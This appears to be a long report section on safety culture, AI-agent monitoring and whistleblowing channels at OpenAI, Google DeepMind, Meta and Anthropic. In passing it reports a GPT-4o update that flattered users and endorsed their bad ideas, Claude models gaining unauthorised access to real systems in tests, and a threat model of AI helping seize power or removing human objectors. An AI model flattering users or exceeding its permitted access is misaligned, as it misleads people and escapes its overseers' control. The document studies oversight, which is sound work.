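French-Owen's account is useful because he left on good terms and had no safety dispute with the company. He helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Dataconomy, a team of about eight engineers, four researchers and a few designers, marketers and managers built and launched it in seven weeks. Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* reports that they worked until 11 p.m. or midnight on most nights and came in at weekends. He was proud of the speed and did not suggest that the team skipped any safety checks.

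French-Owen also thought outsiders were wrong to believe OpenAI neglected safety. According to KnowTechie, he saw serious work inside the company on hate speech, political manipulation, biological weapons and other practical risks, and less on scenarios in which AI takes over. This is compatible with Leike's criticism, because most of the risks French-Owen listed come from people misusing an existing product, while Leike was worried about future models that their developers might be unable to control. A company with hundreds of millions of users would naturally do more about the dangers those users meet every day. But French-Owen spent only about a year at OpenAI, on a product team, and could not have seen everything.

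### How a product culture could weaken safety

Safety culture is the shared habits that decide whether people notice, report and act on danger. The term became common after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The psychologist James Reason later argued that it depends on people being willing to report errors and near misses, which they will do only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly and act on their reports. A product company could unintentionally damage these habits in several ways.

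Deadlines are the simplest pressure on safety testing. Once a company has announced a launch, a delay costs money and embarrasses its managers, while the benefit of another week's testing is uncertain. The evidence for this at OpenAI is fairly strong. Besides compressing its tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update to the same model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It launched the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, and it later called this the wrong decision. The failure was partly caused by the company's trust in a measure of what customers enjoyed.

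Under OpenAI's published rules, safety staff can advise but not veto, and the chief executive has the final say under the Preparedness Framework. The rules do not show decisions moving from safety staff to the teams responsible for launches, and the 2026 reorganisation put safety under research, not product. An independent safety team could at least disagree openly with the people building the model. When one executive is responsible for both research and safety, that disagreement may be settled before the chief executive or the board hears it.

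Secrecy inside a company can also keep a warning from the person who would understand it. OpenAI restricts information partly because the public and the press watch it so closely, and French-Owen described internal chat workspaces with different permissions. With separate leaders for biology and cybersecurity, each might see an acceptable risk while nobody assesses the combined risk. Constantin's article makes this criticism of the July reorganisation, though OpenAI says Jain's role is to assess it. Under the April 2025 framework, any employee may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Nobody has published a case in which compartments at OpenAI hid a danger, so for now the worry is plausible but unproven. Products did not create the secrecy, since the lifelong exit agreements are older than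 any product.

The subtlest mechanism is the normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber O-rings, which hot gas was never supposed to damage. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided the seal had enough safety margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return made the next anomaly easier to accept. On the eve of the Challenger launch in January 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in unusually cold weather. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them. The seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

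Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures rather than knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. Over several years, those procedures had come to treat a warning sign as normal, so an inspector checking for violations would have found very little.

Something similar could happen with AI testing. If a company tests one model for six months and the next for a few weeks, and nothing terrible follows either time, a few days may come to seem sufficient. The reported testing times fit this pattern, but better automated tests could also explain them. Vaughan had a huge archive of NASA documents that recorded how engineers had reasoned about each flight, and no comparable record of OpenAI's decisions is public. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach also suggests that it had not come to see such events as normal. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting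 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused some of its training twice in August and September 2026, and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

### The case for engineering discipline

The argument that products improve safety starts from how research groups usually work. A researcher with a promising idea may change the training code and start an experiment the same afternoon, without telling anyone outside the project. This helps researchers make discoveries and was fairly harmless when models could do little, but it is a bad way to run a system that can break into other computers.

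Companies that operate large online services have had to learn other habits because their failures are expensive and public. After an outage, engineers write an incident review that traces the causes and assigns repairs, ideally without blaming individuals, so that people will admit what they did. Under change control, a second person must approve any change to an important system, and a log records who changed what. In a staged release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users first and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

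OpenAI has adopted versions of all these. Its response to the flattering model is a good example of an incident review. The company withdrew the update within days, published what it had missed, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes a plan for responding to safety incidents and a public log of important changes to the framework, with reasons. Before releasing a model, the company must write down why the risks are acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This last requirement is especially useful because staff can point to the written reasoning when circumstances change.

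But OpenAI wrote that document to comply with Californian and European law, so regulators deserve some of the credit. It could also be stricter in places. The company investigates the causes of every incident but "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". Building a product also doesn't guarantee good engineering. French-Owen found a messy central codebase, written by people ranging from veteran engineers to new PhDs.

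In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that the framework worked, since a company that cared only about revenue would have had an incentive to find that the model fell just short. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on controls from training to release.

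These practices seem clearly better than informal judgement, and a small laboratory would probably not have developed them. NASA also held formal reviews before every shuttle flight, but they failed because engineers who objected had to prove that the launch was unsafe. OpenAI's rules avoid this mistake, at least for its advisers, who should recommend release only if they are confident that the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive can still accept whatever risk remains. An adviser who disagrees can raise a concern internally or appeal to the board, and after that has to consider telling someone outside the company.

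## Research and product work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI might be a special case because it went from nonprofit laboratory to product company within a few years. Google DeepMind and Meta's research group, FAIR, have long relied on parent companies that earn billions from advertising. Anthropic has tried since its founding to both sell AI and make it safer. All three face the same competition as OpenAI, but they have responded differently.

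### Google DeepMind's limits on publishing

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI laboratories: Google Brain in California and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. In 2024 Google moved its remaining model-building teams and its Responsible AI team into the merged laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the Responsible AI team would play a larger role in developing new models. OpenAI gave much the same reason for putting its safety teams under a research leader in 2026.

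In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model, and competitors built on it freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

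Some of the limits seem to protect Google's reputation more than its inventions. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons with competitors that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Blocking such comparisons keeps customers and regulators from learning about a product they already use, whereas delaying a paper about a training method protects a trade secret. A researcher who released the blocked results anyway could be breaking an NDA.

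DeepMind replied that under the rules, researchers learn early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* thought the company now cared more about products and less about sharing results for the public good. The total number of papers doesn't show which ones went unpublished, so it can't settle the disagreement.

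The laboratory may also have lost some independence. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Three engineers thought this shifted power from London to Google's California headquarters. Google disputed that and said the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

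Google's written procedure for releasing models gives reviewers more power than OpenAI's does. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves releases, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. But the forum is part of the laboratory whose models it reviews, so its independence depends on who sits on it and who can overrule it.

Despite commercial pressure, Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro in August 2026, although it had promised in May to do so in June. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's neglect of coding ability, not a safety concern. One of them had long been working 60-hour weeks to help Google catch up, and people that tired are more likely to miss a warning sign.

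### Meta's turn from FAIR to products

The computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, in 2013. By 2025 it was competing with Meta's product teams for computing power, according to Research & Development World. That summer, after a disappointing launch of its latest Llama model, Meta gathered its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, became its head. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) describes another reorganisation of the division in August.

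On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Most of the cuts fell on FAIR, according to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, which cites The New York Times. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the cuts did not affect TBD Lab, which builds Meta's large language models and employs many of its expensive recent recruits. Just under 3,000 people remained, so the division had lost about one in six. Within days Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its virtual-reality "metaverse" work, to run AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). LeCun announced in November that he was leaving.

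Wang defended the cuts in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more scope and impact. He added that Meta was not reducing its investment and would keep hiring leading researchers. His argument about speed is reasonable, but each of those conversations is also a chance for somebody to notice a problem. A company that cuts staff to decide faster should check that it has not lost the people who used to object.

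The cuts are weak evidence about safety, since most of FAIR's work was basic research rather than testing models before release. Meta was also changing its approach to publication. It had let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would need to be careful about what it open-sourced.

Meta revoked the laid-off employees' internal access immediately, although their jobs did not formally end until 21 November. This is a sensible security measure, because a departing employee might copy valuable files. However, anyone who had noticed a danger and not yet reported it could no longer consult the documents that would support a whistleblowing report.

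### Anthropic's growth and its changed commitments

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors will copy a careful company's safety practices if that company succeeds commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses recruitment as its main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

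The commercial half of Anthropic's strategy has worked. The company tripled its workforce in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and listed its shares in November 2026. Before the listing, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and advertising a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

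The safety half depended heavily on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic adopted in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level required. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models become more capable before the safeguards are ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

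Anthropic (2026) said it had been much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help anyone make a weapon. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

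Semafor reports that an executive told TIME, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, which outsiders will review in some circumstances. Anthropic therefore promised to publish more about danger while Google DeepMind was publishing less about its models, though Anthropic may redact parts of the reports.

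GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regarded every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. The critics have the stronger argument. The original policy was valuable because it bound the company when a pause would be expensive, and competitors were always likely to make it expensive. The change also weakens an employee's position. Someone who saw Anthropic train past a threshold without the required safeguards could once have reported a clear breach of policy, but missing a non-binding goal is not a breach. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

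On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no incident prompted the delay.

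Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it for research on making models more capable.

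The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because it announced all this less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, when new shareholders would be watching its growth closely. But it had also been under pressure for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in September, publicly attacking its safety practices. When Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes of pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was larger, but it was still voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

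A deeper objection is that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Amodei concedes this, but says such a company also pulls others towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The six-week delay cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that a company with large revenues and public shareholders can still postpone its most important project for the sake of safety.

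None of the three companies appears to publish regular counts of its safety staff or safety papers, which makes them harder to compare. Anthropic has measured how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it warned that this split is a poor guide to overall effort because safety research usually needs less computing. Anthropic's ratio of engineers to product managers has risen to 17 to 1, which doesn't suggest that its product department is taking over, although engineers build products too.

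### How much of the work AI now does

Many of those engineers no longer write much code. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

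To get this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy. "Leading" a task means that the AI does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. 凤凰网 reports that no category reached complete autonomy, but that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. The exact percentages call for some caution because AI models did the grading, but the direction of change is hard to doubt.

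*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by people and by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps. By August, agents that employees directed personally were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

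Engineers and researchers cannot read everything their agents write, so they choose what to look at. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an estimate that one person would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. Staff have responded by building tools to watch the agents, and they sometimes have one agent review another's work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents still spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person.

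### Fewer people who can refuse

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI systems could replace the people whose help is needed to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or raise the alarm. A leader might, for example, use AI to develop autonomous weapons without human workers who could blow the whistle. The three researchers also feared that a chief executive or government official would demand sole access to the most capable systems, citing security or productivity.

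The argument applies to less dramatic misconduct too. Suppose an executive wants to remove an awkward test from a model's safety evaluation. If a team of engineers has to change the code, several people will know about it and one may object. If agents do the work, perhaps only the person who gave the instruction will know. A well-trained agent might refuse, but the company can retrain it to comply.

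Automation could also reduce the power researchers now have to restrain their employers. According to Curi, an OpenAI investor thinks AI chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. That is true only as long as the companies need those researchers.

So far, though, the number of potential witnesses at Anthropic has grown, because its workforce has tripled. But each of them sees a smaller share of the work. The workforce is also becoming more senior. 华尔街见闻 reports that junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. This could help or harm safety, because senior staff find it easier to object, but junior staff often do the routine tasks in which something odd first turns up.

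### Records in place of witnesses

The main reply is that automated work leaves much fuller records. An AI agent needs instructions, and the company can store those along with every command the agent runs, whereas two managers can agree in person to skip a test and leave no record. Anthropic's roadmap includes a plan to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

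Anthropic already runs two kinds of monitoring, according to 凤凰网. One system checks an agent's actions before they happen. In August it assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. AI then selects the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000, for a human to review. This may catch more misconduct than tired colleagues would, but it depends on the monitoring models recognising misconduct and not sharing the agents' faults.

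*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* provides some reassuring evidence about code quality. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so this was not a controlled experiment. More importantly for safety, deletions and reversals don't capture mistakes that nobody noticed.

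The company also owns the records, and its executives decide how long to keep them, who may search them and what counts as worrying behaviour. A system that looks for suspicious insiders might flag an employee who is collecting evidence for a regulator, since that can look much like theft. The reply is convincing only if someone outside the chain of command can read the records too. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They could fill this role if the company lets them search freely and publish what they find.

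## Internal reporting channels and the campaign to publish them

The best-known internal disclosure at an AI company went directly to the board. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then one of OpenAI's six directors, gave the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever described the memo in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and testified that the directors had asked for it. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

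The memo was mainly about honesty, but some of the evidence given to the directors concerned safety. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

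On 17 November the board removed Altman, telling the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It showed the staff no evidence, partly because, according to Hagey, the details would have exposed Murati as a source. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and a planned sale of employees' shares was now in doubt. Within days more than 700 employees, almost the entire staff, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned after five days, and Sutskever and two of the independent directors lost their board seats.

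Unlike most whistleblowers, Sutskever got his evidence to people with the power to act on it, but nobody independent had tested it first. He testified that the process was rushed, that he had relied on Murati's accounts without checking some of them with the people concerned, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. An outside investigator could have interviewed the executives and given the board findings that it could publish without naming its sources. Those findings might still not have persuaded the staff, who had a lot of money at stake and another employer waiting.

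The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. It concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to Altman's removal, and that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI announced these findings in March 2024 and promised an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### The parts of a working channel

Anonymity is hard to provide at an AI company because only a handful of people may have seen a particular test result, so a report about it could identify the reporter. A form that accepts unsigned messages is not enough because an investigator will usually have questions. Better systems let the reporter log in with a case number and answer follow-up questions without giving a name.

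The investigator should not work for the person accused and needs enough technical knowledge to judge the complaint. Company lawyers are a poor choice. The National Whistleblower Center warns that these lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government (quoted in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies). People who report concerns need a separate route to the board for complaints about senior executives, and someone to appeal to if they think the investigator got it wrong.

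Deadlines and feedback stop a company from ignoring a report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on safety. Its whistleblowing criteria, which come mostly from general standards such as the EU's whistleblowing directive, include acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within three months. Three months is reasonable for a suspected fraud, but far too slow for a warning about a model that the company plans to release next week. AI companies need a faster process for such warnings.

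Finally, the company has to ban retaliation and check afterwards that it has not happened. AIWI points out that such a promise often gives the employee no right to sue, because standard American contracts let the employer end the job at any time. Dodd-Frank's protections against retaliation also don't cover employees who report only internally, which makes this worse.

AIWI cites research by Stephen Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, so they would make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were no riskier. Still, an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it never learns of the report, so AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious internal report is sensible.

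### What five companies promise

OpenAI has published a general policy and Anthropic a narrower one. Most of what is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from their own answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys, including *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), so some of the table is self-reported. The last row gives the institute's score for the quality of each policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
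|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct | None |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside tool | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, under a planned AI protocol | Yes, with no stated safeguards |
| Who handles AI safety reports | Compliance team, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several recipients, including compliance and legal staff | Governance staff, chief AI officer, and director of alignment and risk (planned) | Legal, HR or a manager |
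| Deadlines | 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update (misconduct only) | None known | Apparently 7 days to acknowledge, 90 for an outcome | None known | None |
| Board access | If Compliance escalates | No separate route for reports about executives | Yes | No separate route for reports about executives | None known |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but lists no specific forms |
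| Score out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into two kinds. The first, "misconduct", covers breaches of law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety rules. An investigator without a conflict of interest gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether a violation occurred. The deadlines in the table apply to these cases. In cases of retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about further retaliation.

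"AI Safety Concerns" include unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts about these concerns and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter if they are, or escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It sets no deadline for the review, but tells the reporter when it has ended.

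The division exists because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, and a company could not function if every disagreement led to an investigation. But a tester who warns that a model helps too much with biological weapons would probably get the weaker procedure, unless they could show that somebody had deliberately broken a rule. It would be better to keep that procedure for ordinary disagreements and give warnings of severe harm a short deadline and an appeal to the board committee.

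OpenAI states clearly that staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and it names the California attorney general's hotline. In answer to a survey question about external disclosure, which gave journalists as an example, OpenAI claimed to protect such disclosure fully under every listed condition. But its policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, and mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on the EU.

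Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected noncompliance with the RSP, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not released. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time co-founder Jared Kaplan, unless they concern the officer, in which case they go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Both recipients know the subject well, but neither is independent of the company's leadership. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to add more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It also dropped its pause commitment that month, which left the policy with less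 to cover.

Meta shares its general whistleblower policy only with its own personnel. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate protocol for AI risks, under which all reports would eventually reach the chief AI officer, among others. That is a strange choice, because he runs the division that builds the models and is likely to be responsible for whatever is reported.

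Google appears to have offered the strictest deadlines of the five, along with a right to go to regulators if it misses them. Its employees can presumably read the policies behind this answer, but outsiders can't. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the institute in 2025 that its policy covered violations of law, but did not claim that it covered breaches of the company's own safety framework or dangers that break no rule. An xAI tester with the biological-weapons result might therefore be unable to report it under that policy.

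### The campaign to publish the policies

On 30 July 2025 AIWI called on six companies, the five above and the French developer Mistral, to publish their whistleblowing policies. Supporters included WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations; Daniel Kokotajlo; Stuart Russell; the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig; and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. The other five had published nothing that let outsiders assess their whistleblowing systems.

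AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of transparency. Level 1 means publishing the whole policy, including whom it protects, what they may report, who investigates, the deadlines and the right to appeal. Level 2 means publishing evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints, and how satisfied the whistleblowers were. A company that only says it has a policy is at Level 0. The levels measure only transparency, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a bad policy.

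AIWI mainly argues that staff and job applicants cannot compare protections they cannot read, and that policymakers cannot find the gaps in them. It adds that secrecy gains the company nothing, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. This seems right. The industry's concern about leaked secrets is an objection to protecting certain disclosures, not to publishing the rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that executives fear giving staff a licence to leak secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar argument in lobbying against whistleblower laws. A more plausible worry about publication is that a published promise is easier to quote in court. AIWI would see that as an advantage, since it wants the policies to create rights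 that individuals can enforce.

One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. OpenAI discussed its three-page policy with AIWI and in January 2026 replaced it with a 13-page version. AIWI found that the new version fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them, so the campaign may not deserve much of the credit.

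AIWI praised Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about regulatory pressure is doubtful, because Anthropic published two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. That law requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, though not to publish their policies.

When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, four of the six companies still had not published a whistleblowing policy, down from five. The four were Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic had published only a partial policy. No company had reached Level 2, though Anthropic has come closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and to hold internal and external reviews.

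### The index scores

The Future of Life Institute scored the policies by rating each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection, investigation, management of the system, and AI safety. It used published documents and survey answers, and gave zero where it had no information. No company outside the five in the table scored above 0.5. Alibaba and Mistral got 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero.

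The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy expressly promises it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such commitment in the policy. AIWI's reading is closer to the text, which does not list the board among the places to take a complaint. Google's score is even harder to interpret because it depends heavily on unpublished policies.

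None of the companies scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, having outsiders certify it, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case. Only Meta scored for training its staff and managers, and it got full marks.

### What staff think of the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's internal system. One respondent felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training, which would deter the people who needed it. According to the launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, every insider AIWI had spoken to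 supported publication.

AIWI has not given a sample size, response rate or full list of questions with these findings. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The quotations show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how many. The Future of Life Institute suggests a better test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the five companies appears to have published such a survey. Running one would cost very little, and a company confident in its culture should want to publish the results.

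### How companies handle real cases

A company can follow its whistleblowing policy badly or not at all. A manager who would never fire a whistleblower might leave them out of meetings or move them to a dull project. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone, but that is hard to prove. A company may also have too few investigators, or ones too junior to challenge a famous researcher.

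Meta shows how much a company's conduct can differ from its policy. It got full marks for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation, but it also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging it. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement that she signed when she left, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A critical memoir is not the same as a confidential safety report, but an employee deciding whether to make such a report will probably think more about the penalty than the policy. OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026 also raise the question of whether its conduct matches its promises.

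Accusations can mislead too. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, claimed the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct. Google had dismissed the manager, but an employment tribunal rejected all her claims. Outsiders could not have predicted the ruling from Google's code of conduct or from her complaint.

Level 2 statistics would help, but a company with no reports may have either no problems or staff who are afraid to report them. A 2020 study from George Washington University, cited by AIWI, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a heavily used channel is often working well.

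If an AI company received only three safety reports in a year and published a summary of each, colleagues could easily guess who had made them. The company could instead publish totals covering several years, and let an outside auditor read the case files and report whether the investigators were independent, met their deadlines and checked for retaliation afterwards.

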